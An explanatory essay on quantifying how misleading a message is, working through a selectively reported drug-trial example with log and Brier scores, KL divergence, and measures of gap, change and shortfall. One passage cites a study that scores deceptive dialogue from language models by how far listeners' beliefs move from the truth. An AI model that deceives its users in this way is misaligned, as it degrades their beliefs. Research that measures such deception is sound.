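# Measuring how misleading a message is: belief divergence and accuracy scores

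## What it means to measure how misleading a message is

A message is misleading when it leaves its recipient with worse beliefs about some question, and it can do this without containing a false sentence. Suppose a company runs five trials of a new drug, and two favour the drug while three go against it. The company truthfully announces that two trials found the drug effective, but does not mention the other three. A doctor who reads the announcement will probably become more confident that the drug works, though all five results together would have given her reason to doubt it.

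Philosophers and economists have developed ways to quantify how the announcement changed the doctor's beliefs. A measure of this change should have a sign that shows whether the announcement misled her at all and a size that shows how badly. The size matters to anyone comparing messages, such as a regulator deciding which of fifty advertisements to pursue first.

Any measure of how misleading a message is depends on both the message and its receiver. A specialist who already knows about the three missing trials can read the same announcement without being misled. The US Federal Trade Commission addresses this by considering how a practice affects a consumer who acts reasonably, as the economist Sobel (2019) notes in *Lying and Deception in Games*. Anyone who measures misleadingness likewise has to choose a real or imagined receiver before calculating a score.

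### Misleading, lying, deceiving and withholding

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Sobel counts a message as a lie when its accepted meaning rules out what the speaker believes to be true, and his definition does not involve the listener. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, likewise requires that a liar make a statement they believe is false, or at least do not believe is true. Everyday usage mostly agrees. Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four stories that subjects most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false. By any of these accounts, the drug company did not lie.

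Not every lie misleads. Sellers inflate their claims and professors inflate their letters of recommendation, but a reader who expects the inflation discounts it and ends up with accurate beliefs. *Truth and Deception* (2026) finds a similar effect in an economic model. When the cost of deceiving the receiver rises, the sender's messages become more informative but also more biased on average. The receiver expects more information and so responds more strongly to messages, which gives the sender more reason to exaggerate. The exaggeration doesn't distort the receiver's beliefs because the receiver can predict it.

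On the traditional definition, which Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers use "mislead" more broadly, to include causing false beliefs by accident. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a Friday talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes away expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Steffi misled Paul by accident, so on the traditional definition she did not deceive him.

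Butterflies have no intentions about what birds believe, so biologists need a different criterion for deception. Like many students of animal behaviour, Fallis and Lewis ask in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* whether the sender benefits from misleading the receiver. A forum post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, explains that this benefit separates signals optimised to produce wrong predictions from signals that happened to produce one. A measure of misleadingness can leave out both intention and benefit, since neither is a fact about the receiver's beliefs. Showing that the company deceived the doctor would require further evidence about what the company wanted or gained.

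It is harder to decide whether withholding information counts as misleading. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan counted it as deception to prevent someone from acquiring a true belief, for instance by hiding the part of a newspaper that reports a distant earthquake. Mahon records the reply that this only keeps the person ignorant, and that not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, similarly argues that some signals the philosopher Brian Skyrms had called deceptive only leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been, which Fallis does not count as misleading her. On this view, if the drug company had published none of its trials, it would only have left the doctor ignorant. Publishing just two of the five trials is different, because a doctor who takes them for a fair sample will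 draw a wrong conclusion.

### Why false belief is too narrow a test

Fallis and Lewis point out that a message can mislead without giving the receiver an outright false belief, so the simplest test, checking for false beliefs, misses a lot. A weather report may raise your confidence in rain without convincing you that it will rain. Similarly, a big bet in poker can succeed as a bluff by creating enough doubt to make an opponent fold, even if it doesn't persuade him that the bettor has a strong hand.

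If belief is just confidence above some threshold, we need a way to set the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes one derivation. If a true belief has the value *R* and a false belief has the value −*W*, believing a claim has a higher expected value than suspending judgement exactly when one's confidence in the claim exceeds *W*/(*R* + *W*). With *R* = 1 and *W* = 2 the threshold is 2/3, and with *R* = 2 and *W* = 3 it is 3/5. A reader who is 65% confident in a false claim therefore believes it under the second pair of values but not under the first. Any threshold also makes the test crude. If the threshold is 60%, a message that raises confidence in a false claim from 59% to 61% counts as misleading, but one that raises it from 5% to 59% does not.

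Sobel, an economist, faces the same problem in defining deception. Hardly any messages would count as deceptive if they had to leave the receiver giving the truth zero probability, and far too many would count if they only had to leave the receiver less than certain of the truth.

Counting bad statements works no better. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a study of text-generating AI systems, compares several ways of scoring a conversation for deception. A count of falsehoods can miss plausible framing that misleads, and a count of deceptive statements misses omissions of critical information, which is the method the drug company used. The study instead proposes measuring how far the listener's beliefs move toward or away from the truth. The weakness of this score is that it also depends on the listener. A listener who overreacts to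 minor cues makes the speaker look more deceptive than the words justify, and one who resists all persuasion makes the speaker look less deceptive.

### Credences, updating and scores

To measure a change in distance one needs degrees of belief. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. The receiver's credences before the message are the prior, and the credences afterwards are the posterior. Bayesian updating, or conditionalization, connects them. When a person learns *E* and nothing more, the new credence in a hypothesis *H* is the share of the old credence in *E* that also went to *H*:

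posterior credence in *H* = prior credence in (*H* and *E*) ÷ prior credence in *E*

An example from Fallis and Lewis shows the arithmetic. In a hypothetical species, half the females are terrestrial and half are amphibious, and they signal to males before mating. A terrestrial female sends signal M1 with probability 3/4 and M3 otherwise. An amphibious female sends M1 with probability 3/8, M2 with probability 3/8 and M3 otherwise. For a male, the prior probability that a female is terrestrial and sends M1 is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the prior probability that she is amphibious and sends M1 is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. The total probability of M1 is therefore 9/16. After receiving M1, his posterior probability is (3/8) / (9/16) = 2/3 that she is terrestrial and 1/3 that she is amphibious.

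This male takes into account how often each type of female sends each signal. Sobel calls a receiver "credulous" if they take a message at its accepted meaning. A credulous doctor who hears from a company about two successful trials updates on the successes alone, while a warier one also considers that the company chose to tell her about them, and may end up much less impressed.

A scoring rule is a function that gives the inaccuracy of a set of credences once the truth is fixed. Higher scores mean worse credences here, though many philosophers reverse the sign and speak of epistemic utility. Two of the best-known rules are these:

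log score = −ln(credence in the true hypothesis)

Brier score = the sum, over all the hypotheses, of (credence − truth value)²

The truth value is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Here are the male's scores before and after he receives M1.

| | Credence in the truth | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| After M1, if the female is amphibious | 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
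| After M1, if the female is terrestrial | 2/3 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

If the female is amphibious, M1 misleads the male, raising his log score by 0.41 and his Brier score by 0.39. These two figures can't be compared directly because the scales differ. If she is terrestrial, the same signal makes his credences more accurate.

Fallis and Lewis think that the amphibious female may not have deceived the male, even though her message misled him. In their example, sending M1 gives her a payoff of 4, while M3, which leaves his credences unchanged, would have given her 12. Selection would work against her sending M1, so the misleading could be an accident.

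The scoring rule should be strictly proper, which means that anyone with a set of probabilities expects those probabilities, and no others, to be the least inaccurate. The male in the earlier example, who gives a probability of 2/3 that the female is terrestrial, expects a Brier score of 2/3 × 0.22 + 1/3 × 0.89, or 0.44. If he became certain that she is terrestrial, he would expect 1/3 × 2, or 0.67, so he has no reason to change his probabilities. A rule that uses absolute differences instead of squared ones also rewards closeness to the truth, but it rewards overconfidence too. Under that rule, he expects 0.89 if he keeps his probabilities and 0.67 if he becomes certain. A measure built on it would count a message that pushed a reader from a well-founded 2/3 to groundless certainty as an expected improvement.

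The philosopher James M. Joyce also gives a general argument for strict propriety, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Joyce holds that every set of probabilities is the only rational response to some body of evidence. If a rule is not strictly proper, then for at least one set of probabilities, someone who holds it will expect a different set to score at least as well, and could rationally switch. The original set could then never be the only rational response, which contradicts Joyce's premise. Alan Hájek has criticised the argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

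Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that under a suitable scoring rule, conditionalization has the best expected accuracy of any way of responding to evidence, including ignoring it. True evidence therefore improves accuracy in expectation, though it can worsen it in a given case. For example, the male's expected Brier score, averaged over all the signals he might receive, improves from 0.50 to 0.375, but M1 from an amphibious female worsens his actual score to 0.89.

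### From signals to accuracy

Much of the formal work on misleading signals grew out of the sender-receiver game, which David Lewis described in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who has not observed the state chooses what to do. Lewis studied players with the same interests. Skyrms, in his 2010 book *Signals*, also considered players whose interests conflict, so he needed a definition of deception. He called a signal misleading if it moves the probability of a state "in the wrong direction", either by lowering the probability of the true state or by raising that of a false one. He defined it in terms of probabilities rather than mental states because even bacteria exchange signals.

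Fallis and Peter Lewis (not the Lewis who invented the game) keep the idea of movement away from the truth but reject Skyrms's way of measuring it, which goes wrong when there are three or more states. They propose that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. They do not choose between the log and Brier scores, because the proposed measures agree on the cases they need. They also note that Skyrms already had a suitable measure in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. He used it to measure the information in a signal, and the KL divergence of a set of credences from certainty in the truth is their log score.

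Fallis and Lewis require the resulting beliefs to be worse than the receiver's earlier beliefs. Sobel instead requires them to be worse than the beliefs that another available message would have produced.

### The choices a measurer has to make

To measure how misleading the drug company's announcement is, we first have to choose a target belief, the ideal belief state from which we measure distances. The target could be the truth about the drug, or it could be the full-information posterior, meaning the credences the doctor would have after learning all the relevant evidence the company holds. We then choose a comparison belief, which is what the doctor would have believed if the company had not made this announcement. This could be her prior, her belief if the company had stayed silent, or her belief after another announcement it could have made.

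The measurer must then pick the propositions to score, since an announcement about effectiveness may also shift what the doctor thinks about side effects or the company. Next, the measurer must choose a scoring rule. If the announcement made some of the scored beliefs more accurate and others less, the measurer has to decide whether it misled her overall. If the doctors are real rather than imagined, someone must also infer their credences before and after the announcement from what they are willing to report.

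## Calculating the gap, the change and the shortfall

The rest is arithmetic once someone has made those choices, and the drug company's announcement is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the doctor starts at even odds that the drug works, and a trial comes out positive 75% of the time if it does and 25% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the drug works by 3, and a negative result divides them by 3. The calculation has five steps.

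1. List the states of the world so that exactly one of them is true. Here they are "the drug works" and "the drug doesn't work".
2. Write down the target belief, *t*. If the target is the full-information posterior, two positive and three negative results turn even odds into odds of 1 to 3, so *t* gives 0.25 to "works" and 0.75 to "doesn't work".
3. Write down the prior, *p*, which is 0.5 for each state.
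4. Write down the posterior, *q*. A credulous doctor who reads about two positive trials multiplies her odds by 9, which takes her to 0.9 for "works" and 0.1 for "doesn't work".
5. Compute how far *q* lies from *t*, and compare that with how far *p*, or the belief after some other message, lies from *t*.

### From scores to distances

Step 5 compares two sets of credences, whereas a scoring rule compares credences with the truth. One way to use a scoring rule here is to ask how inaccurate the doctor's credences look to a colleague who has read all five trials and therefore holds the target belief.

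The colleague thinks there is a 25% chance that the drug works, in which case the doctor's log score will be −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If the drug doesn't work, which the colleague thinks is 75% likely, the doctor's score will be −ln 0.1, or 2.303. On average, the colleague expects the doctor to score 0.25 × 0.105 + 0.75 × 2.303 = 1.753. By the same method, the colleague expects their own credences to score 0.562. The difference, 1.191, is the extra inaccuracy that the colleague expects from the doctor.

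This extra inaccuracy is the divergence of *q* from *t*. If S(*q*, *x*) is the inaccuracy of *q* when state *x* is true, then

D(*t*, *q*) = Σ *t*(*x*) · S(*q*, *x*) − Σ *t*(*x*) · S(*t*, *x*)

where each sum runs over all the states. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) gives the identity in this form and calls the subtracted term the entropy of *t*, a measure of how uncertain the target belief itself is. The statisticians Grünwald and Dawid, whose definition *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) adopts, describe a divergence as the extra penalty for believing one distribution when another is correct.

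Strict propriety makes the formula usable as a distance, because it guarantees that D(*t*, *q*) is zero when the doctor's credences match the target and positive whenever they don't. Under the absolute-difference rule, which isn't strictly proper, a doctor who became certain that the drug is useless would have a divergence of −0.25, which is lower than the zero she would get by matching the target.

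Putting the log score into the formula gives KL divergence:

D(*t*, *q*) = Σ *t*(*x*) · (−ln *q*(*x*)) − Σ *t*(*x*) · (−ln *t*(*x*)) = Σ *t*(*x*) · ln(*t*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) = KL(*t*‖*q*)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), a paper about why people say things like "around twenty", derives the same formula from how much more surprised a listener will be than the speaker when both learn the truth. The average uses the speaker's credences as weights because the speaker has seen more evidence and so can better estimate what they will both learn.

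For the Brier score the derivation takes one more line. Lewis and Fallis (2016), in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, write the score when state *i* is true as (1 − *q*ᵢ)² plus the squares of the credences in all the false states. Multiplying out gives 1 − 2*q*ᵢ + Σ*q*ⱼ². Someone who holds *t* therefore expects *q* to score 1 − 2Σ*t*ⱼ*q*ⱼ + Σ*q*ⱼ², and expects *t* to score 1 − Σ*t*ⱼ². Subtracting leaves

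D(*t*, *q*) = Σ *t*ⱼ² − 2Σ *t*ⱼ*q*ⱼ + Σ *q*ⱼ² = Σ (*t*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ)²

which is the squared distance between the two sets of credences. For the doctor it comes to (0.25 − 0.9)² + (0.75 − 0.1)² = 0.845.

If the target *t* is 1 for the true state and 0 elsewhere, each divergence equals the score it came from. The KL divergence becomes −ln *q*(true state), which is the log score. The squared distance is then measured from the truth values, which makes it the Brier score, as *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) points out. Each formula therefore works whether the target is the truth or the full-information posterior.

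Two conventions vary between papers and affect whether their figures can be compared. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the divergence with the assessed belief first and the target second, the reverse of the order here. For a yes-or-no question, they also define the Brier score on one of the two credences instead of both, which halves every number and would turn 0.845 into 0.4225. They also note that several popular distances between probability distributions, including total variation, do not come from any proper scoring rule, so they can't be read as extra expected inaccuracy.

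### The three quantities

With a divergence in hand, the definitions are short.

gap = D(*t*, *q*)

change = D(*t*, *q*) − D(*t*, *p*)

shortfall = D(*t*, *q*) − the smallest gap that any available message would have left

The gap describes the doctor's belief after the message. The change compares that with her belief before the message, and is positive if the message made things worse. The shortfall compares it with the best the company could have done for her. Here are the gaps and changes for a credulous doctor after four reports, assuming she keeps her prior if she hears nothing.

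| What the company reports | Doctor's credence that the drug works | KL gap | KL change | Brier gap | Brier change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two positive trials | 0.9 | 1.191 | +1.060 | 0.845 | +0.720 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.131 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| The three negative trials | 0.036 | 0.298 | +0.167 | 0.092 | −0.033 |
| All five trials | 0.25 | 0 | −0.131 | 0 | −0.125 |

Under either scoring rule, reporting the two positive trials does by far the most damage. For the report of the three negative trials, even the sign of the change depends on the rule. That report moves the doctor's odds in the right direction but much too far, to 1 to 27 when the full evidence supports 1 to 3. By the log score this leaves her worse off than silence would, but by the Brier score she is slightly better off.

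The shortfall depends on which messages count as available. If the company could have published all five trials, the smallest available gap is zero, so the shortfall of the actual announcement is its full gap of 1.191 nats. If the company could publish only the positive trials, only the negative ones, or nothing, then publishing nothing gives the smallest KL gap, and the shortfall drops to 1.060 nats. This shortfall equals the change only because publishing nothing leaves the doctor at her prior.

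An incomplete message can still leave no gap. If the company had reported one negative trial and omitted the other four, a credulous doctor would have arrived at odds of 1 to 3, exactly the target. That report would not be candid, but these quantities assess the beliefs a report produces, and an incomplete report sometimes produces the right ones by luck.

Change and shortfall can also have opposite implications, as in an example from *On the Optimality of Vagueness*. A speaker and a listener both start with equal credence in every whole number from 0 to 8. The speaker then observes something that rules out only 0 and 8 but makes it 96% likely that the number is 3, 4 or 5. She could say "between 1 and 7", the narrowest range she can be sure contains the number. The listener's credence in each remaining number would rise from 1/9 to 1/7, so the change would be ln(7/9), or −0.251 nats, which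 is an improvement.

But "around 4" would have been better still. A listener who doesn't know how wide a range the speaker means by "around" gives more credence to numbers closer to 4, because they are more likely to fall inside that range. If all the ranges are equally likely, the listener ends up with 0.20 for 4 and 0.16 for each of 3 and 5, compared with 0.14 for each after "between 1 and 7". However the speaker divides the remaining 4%, "around 4" leaves a KL gap at least 0.085 nats smaller. Saying "between 1 and 7" therefore improves the listener's beliefs but still has a positive shortfall. The paper assumes that a cooperative speaker chooses the message with the smallest gap, which means that speaker's shortfall is always zero.

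### Negative information

The entropy of the target appears in both gaps, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

change = Σ *t*(*x*) · [S(*q*, *x*) − S(*p*, *x*)]

In other words, the change is the average amount by which the message worsens the receiver's score, with weights from the target belief. This holds for every scoring rule. For the log score it becomes

change = Σ *t*(*x*) · ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

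The announcement improved the doctor's log score by 0.588 if the drug works and worsened it by 1.609 if it doesn't. Weighting these changes by 0.25 and 0.75 gives an average worsening of 1.060, the figure in the table.

Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, derive the same expression with its sign reversed by asking how much information an update carries. They require the measure to be an average weighted by the best-supported belief, to add up across independent questions, to be zero when beliefs don't move, and never to be negative when beliefs move to the best-supported belief itself. Only Σ *t* · ln(*q*/*p*), times a positive constant that sets the unit, meets all four requirements. It can be negative for other moves, which they take to indicate that the update was misleading. Because the sign is reversed, an update with −1 nat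 of information has a change of +1.

The paper motivates its measure with an image classifier that reads handwritten digits. Before seeing an image, the classifier gives each digit a probability of 0.1. After seeing one image, it gives "0" a probability of 0.952. The KL divergence between its new and old probabilities is 3.02 bits, whether or not the image shows a 0. The paper's measure is 3.25 bits if the correct label is 0, and −7.11 bits if someone has labelled the image as a 3.

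The doctor's case also shows that how strongly a message sways its audience does not measure how badly it misleads them. The distance she moved, KL(*q*‖*p*), is 0.368 nats. If the company had reported two negative trials instead of two positive ones, she would have gone from 0.5 to 0.1 and moved the same distance, but the change would have been −0.038, a small improvement.

Honest evidence can also have a positive change. Duersch and Catanach simulated a million experiments in which an observer takes 10 noisy readings of an unknown quantity, updates on them, and later reassesses that first update using more readings. The first update's information is always positive at first, because the observer's new belief is then also the best-supported one. As readings accumulate, it turns negative in a few runs. In the worst of the million runs, it reached −11.53 bits after 70 more readings, because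 the first 10 had been unusual. When Duersch and Catanach drew the first 10 readings from a different source than the rest, it fell to −47.91 bits after only 10 more. They put the probability of a genuine run going that low at under 2⁻¹⁵⁵.

So an extreme value is a reason to suspect that something is wrong with the evidence, but a moderate one could be bad luck. The doctor's 1.060 nats is moderate. If the company had picked two of its five trials at random, there would have been a one in ten chance that both were positive, and in that case she would have been misled by the same amount.

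Changes also add up over a series of messages, as long as the target stays fixed. If the doctor reads about the positive trials one at a time, the first moves her belief from 0.5 to 0.75 and contributes 0.418 nats, and the second moves it from 0.75 to 0.9 and contributes 0.642 nats. A regulator can therefore divide the total among a run of advertisements. If new evidence changes the target, the regulator has to recalculate every share.

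### A doctor who expects selective reporting

All these figures assume that the doctor takes the results at face value. Suppose instead that she knows the company ran five trials and publishes only its successes. When she reads about two positive trials, she infers that the other three failed. Her odds become 1 to 3, her credence becomes 0.25, and the gap falls to zero. She has learned everything the company knows from the same announcement that badly misled the credulous doctor, and the change is now −0.131.

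The economic model in *Truth and Deception* relies on the same effect. The sender's deception cost is proportional to the squared difference between what the receiver expects and what the sender's own evidence supports, so exaggeration that the receiver sees through adds nothing to it. This squared difference is a gap with the sender's evidence as the target. For a yes-or-no question, the expected value is the credence, so the squared difference for the credulous doctor is (0.9 − 0.25)² = 0.4225, half the Brier gap.

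A receiver can also correct for a bias that isn't there. Suppose the company ran only two trials, both positive, and published both, but the doctor wrongly believes that it is hiding three failures. The full evidence supports 0.9, but she ends up at 0.25. Her KL gap is 0.951 nats, compared with 0.368 at her prior, so the change is +0.583 even though the report was true and complete. We can't tell from this number whether the company or the doctor's suspicion is to blame.

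### Information withheld and information misread

So far we have assumed that the company got two positives and three negatives, but before running the trials it could have got anything from zero to five positives. If the receiver is Bayesian and knows the speaker's reporting policy, the KL gap averaged over all these possible results equals the information about the state that the speaker withheld.

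Let *H* be the state, *E* all the speaker's evidence and *M* the message, and suppose the speaker chooses *M* on the basis of *E* alone. The mutual information I(*H*; *E*) is the average amount by which learning *E* reduces uncertainty about *H*, where entropy measures the uncertainty. The identity is

average KL gap = I(*H*; *E* | *M*) = I(*H*; *E*) − I(*H*; *M*)

The middle term, conditional mutual information, measures how much someone who already has the message would still learn from the evidence. The identity holds because the KL gap is the receiver's expected log score minus the entropy of the target. A receiver who understands the policy has credences that match how often each state occurs after each message, so her average log score equals her average remaining uncertainty. The average entropy of the target is the uncertainty that would remain after all the evidence. Subtracting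 the second quantity from the first gives the part of her uncertainty that the speaker could have removed but didn't.

In *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference*, Bansal, Poudel and Scott (2026) prove the identity for the case of a statistician who, with no intent to mislead, compresses a data set into a short summary and draws conclusions from the summary alone. *Information Complexity and the Quest for Interactive Compression (A Survey)* (2015) states in general terms that if the conditional mutual information is large, beliefs without the extra evidence are on average far from beliefs with it.

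In the drug example, a doctor at even odds has an uncertainty of 0.693 nats. Reading five trials would lower this to 0.267 on average, so the trials carry 0.426 nats of information about the drug. The average gap depends on how much of that information she receives.

| Policy, known to the doctor | Information in the message | Average KL gap |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0.426 |
| Say only whether most trials were positive | 0.360 | 0.066 |
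| Publish only the successes, out of a known five | 0.426 | 0 |
| Publish everything | 0.426 | 0 |

The first row shows why the gap alone can't measure how misleading a message is. The company publishes nothing and the doctor's beliefs don't change, yet this row has the largest gap in the table. The gap comes from her ignorance, and its size doesn't distinguish ignorance from a false conclusion.

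Some work still uses the gap this way. *A Mathematical Framework for Misinformation Propagation in Complex Networks* (2025) defines the misinformation at a point in a network as the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one perceived there, and averages this over the network. In that model, the perceived distribution differs from the true one because errors are introduced as information travels, so the comparison gap is effectively zero and can be left out without affecting the result. For people who knew little to begin with, the same formula would give a positive misinformation score even if nobody had told them anything.

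Subtracting the prior's gap removes the problem. Before any message, the average gap is I(*H*; *E*), so the average change is −I(*H*; *M*). This change is zero for the silent company and negative for every informative policy. Listening therefore cannot make a receiver who understands the policy worse off on average, which agrees with Greaves and Wallace's result about conditionalization.

Individual messages can still mislead the receiver. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) studies a sender who announces a reporting policy in advance and sticks to it. The paper calls a policy truthful information hiding if it groups several states under one message, and misinformation if it sends messages at random in a way that mixes states together. Suppose a company knows for certain whether its drug works, and endorses every drug that works and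 half of those that don't. This policy is misinformation under the paper's definition. A doctor who knows the policy and starts with a probability of 1/2 that the drug works moves to 2/3 after an endorsement and to 0 otherwise.

Her average gap under this policy is 0.477 nats, compared with 0.693 under total silence, so by this measure the misinformation policy is better than saying nothing. But whenever the company endorses a useless drug, her credence in the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/3, just as the male's did when an amphibious female sent M1. Her shifts in belief balance out across messages because of a constraint that Kazıklı and colleagues call Bayes plausibility, which requires her posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, to average back to her prior. If an endorsement raises her hopes, non-endorsements must lower them. Anyone reporting a figure should therefore say whether it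 describes one message or a whole policy.

For receivers who don't understand the policy, Bansal and colleagues show that the average gap splits in two:

average KL gap = information withheld + average KL(correct reading ‖ actual reading)

The correct reading is the posterior that a Bayesian who knew the policy would have formed from the same message, and the actual reading is the receiver's own posterior. The credulous doctor shows how large the added term can be. If the company always publishes its successes and nothing else, it withholds no information from anyone who knows that it ran five trials. But a doctor who takes the successes at face value has an average gap of 0.589 nats, all of it from misreading. Her gap would have been 0.426 nats if the company had published nothing, so on average she does worse by listening. The company could close her gap without publishing another result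 by telling her how many trials it ran and that it reports only the successes, provided that she then draws the right conclusion.

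## Choosing the target: the truth or the full-information posterior

The drug company's announcement scored badly because we compared the doctor's belief with what all five trials support. We could have compared it with the truth about the drug instead. Fallis and Lewis use this standard when they say that a misleading signal takes the receiver further from the truth. Sobel uses what the speaker believes as the standard. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) uses what the receiver would endorse if she had better information and enough time to think.

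In a basic sender-receiver game, the two targets are the same because the sender has seen the true state of the world. As Fallis and Lewis note, every state then has a probability of zero or one from the sender's standpoint. A receiver who learned everything the sender knows would therefore learn the truth. The targets differ when the speaker has evidence that falls short of proof, as the drug company does.

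### When the truth and the evidence disagree

Three of the five trials went against the drug, but given the company's evidence, there is still a one in four chance that it works. Here are the credulous doctor's log scores if the drug works and if it doesn't, starting from even odds.

| What the company reports | Doctor's credence that the drug works | Log score if it works | Log score if it doesn't |
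|---|---|---|---|
| The two positive trials | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| All five trials | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.288 |

If the drug works, the truth target ranks the cherry-picked announcement best and full disclosure worst. Full disclosure has a positive change of 0.693 nats, so by this standard a company that published everything misled the doctor, while one that hid three failures helped her. If the drug doesn't work, the ranking reverses. Switching to the Brier score doesn't remove the conflict, because it gives the same two rankings.

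The full-information posterior uses both columns. Weighting them by 0.25 and 0.75 gives the three reports average scores of 1.753, 0.693 and 0.562. Nobody with only the company's evidence could average below 0.562, and subtracting it from each score leaves the gaps of 1.191, 0.131 and 0 from the previous section.

The conflict also arises in Sobel's example of a forecaster who has expert information that the chance of rain is 95% but reports 5%. Sobel is inclined to call the report a lie, though one that would be hard to prove. On the one such day in twenty when it stays dry, a listener who trusted the report has a log score of 0.051, where lower is better, while an honest forecast would have given her 3.00. The report therefore left her closer to the truth than an honest forecast would have, even though, whatever the weather, it left a gap of 2.65 nats between her belief and the one the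 forecaster's evidence supported.

### Judging an outcome and judging a speaker

The right target depends on what the measurer wants to know. A hospital that wants to find the doctors with dangerously wrong beliefs about the drug should use the truth if it can. If the drug works, a doctor whose credence that it works is 0.9 is unlikely to withhold it, however she became confident. The hospital only needs to know the doctor's credence and whether the drug works, so it doesn't need to see the company's files.

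When a regulator judges a company's conduct, the truth target can give different scores to companies that behaved identically. Suppose two companies have identical trial results for two different drugs and publish identical announcements. If only one of the drugs works, the truth target gives that company a change of −0.588 and the other a change of +1.609, though both had the same information. A regulator who relied on these figures would let a quarter of such companies off. It would also find, a quarter of the time, that a company that published all its results had misled doctors.

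The full-information posterior avoids both mistakes. If the regulator knows what evidence the company had, it can calculate this posterior on the day of the announcement instead of waiting years to find out whether the drug works. Without access to the company's files, it can still estimate the average change in belief from old cases whose outcomes are now known. Of 100 announcements like this one, about 25 will concern drugs that work, so the average change measured from the truth will be about 1.060 nats, the same as the change measured from the full-information posterior.

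The truth target is therefore a much better guide to a company's conduct over many cases than in one, where it is noisy, provided that the drugs work about as often as the evidence suggests. This applies to changes but not to gaps, because every gap measured from the truth includes the 0.562 nats that the company could not have removed.

### Whether matching the evidence matters in itself

If the drug works, a doctor who thinks there is a 0.9 probability that it does is closer to the truth than one who thinks the probability is 0.25, even though the full evidence supports 0.25. Philosophers disagree about whether the first doctor's belief falls short in any way. In *Accuracy and Evidence*, Pettigrew (2014) considers four ways the goal of matching one's evidence might relate to the goal of accuracy.

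Matching the evidence could be a side constraint, which would rule out 0.9 however accurate it is. It could also be a separate good that we weigh against accuracy, so the doctor's overall position would depend on how much each counts. Or the two goods could be incomparable, and then there may be no answer to whether she is better off at 0.9 or 0.25. Pettigrew defends the remaining option, that accuracy is the only goal and matching the evidence is a by-product of pursuing it. On that view, 0.9 is the doctor's better credence, though she reached it by luck.

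Pettigrew argues, in part, that the other views create a problem for an argument by Joyce. Joyce argued that if your credences break the laws of probability, some other credences are certain to be more accurate. Suppose you give 0.2 to rain and 0.7 to no rain, which don't add up to 1. By the Brier score, where lower is better, 0.25 and 0.75 would be more accurate either way, scoring 1.125 instead of 1.13 if it rains and 0.125 instead of 0.13 if it doesn't.

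But suppose your evidence requires a credence of 0.2 in rain. Every pair of credences that is more accurate than yours whether or not it rains has a different credence in rain. If evidence is a side constraint, you aren't allowed to adopt any of those pairs, and Joyce's argument no longer gives you a reason to abandon yours.

Anyone who thinks that only accuracy matters has to explain why evidence seems to matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes an approach that derives the rules of evidence from accuracy one at a time, with separate arguments for conditionalization, for matching one's credences to known chances, and for spreading them evenly when one has no evidence. Meacham, in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, objects that these arguments use different principles of rational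 choice, which may be incompatible, and doubts that they are all purely about truth.

We can use the full-information posterior as the target without settling this dispute. Even if only accuracy matters, the company could not aim at the truth directly. Given what it knew, a credence of 0.25 had the best expected accuracy, and steering the doctor to 0.9 made her expected accuracy much worse. Someone who values matching the evidence for its own sake has a further reason to object.

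The dispute matters more when we assess the lucky doctor herself. *On Justified Credence* considers capping her "meritorious accuracy" at the accuracy of the credence that her evidence supported, to separate merit from luck. If the drug works, her log score at 0.9 is 0.105. With that cap, if she had known about all five trials, her best possible score on merit would have been 1.386, and the remaining improvement of 1.281 nats would have been luck.

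### The speaker's own credences

Speakers can only act on what they believe, which is a reason to judge them by their own credences. Sobel calls a message strongly deceptive if another message would have moved the receiver's beliefs closer to the sender's along the straight line between them. All beliefs lie on one line when there are only two states of the world, but with three or more states, few messages produce beliefs exactly on the line between receiver and sender, so Sobel expects strong deception to be unusual.

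When the speaker is mistaken, this target still measures sincerity but no longer measures how well the speaker informed the listener. Suppose a clerk at the drug company files one of the three failures as a success. The company now believes three of its five trials succeeded, so its credence is 0.75. It reports all five results as filed, and the doctor's credence also becomes 0.75. Measured from the company's credences, her gap is zero and the change is −0.131. Measured from what the real results support, her gap is 0.549 and the change is +0.418, so the report misled her even though the company was sincere.

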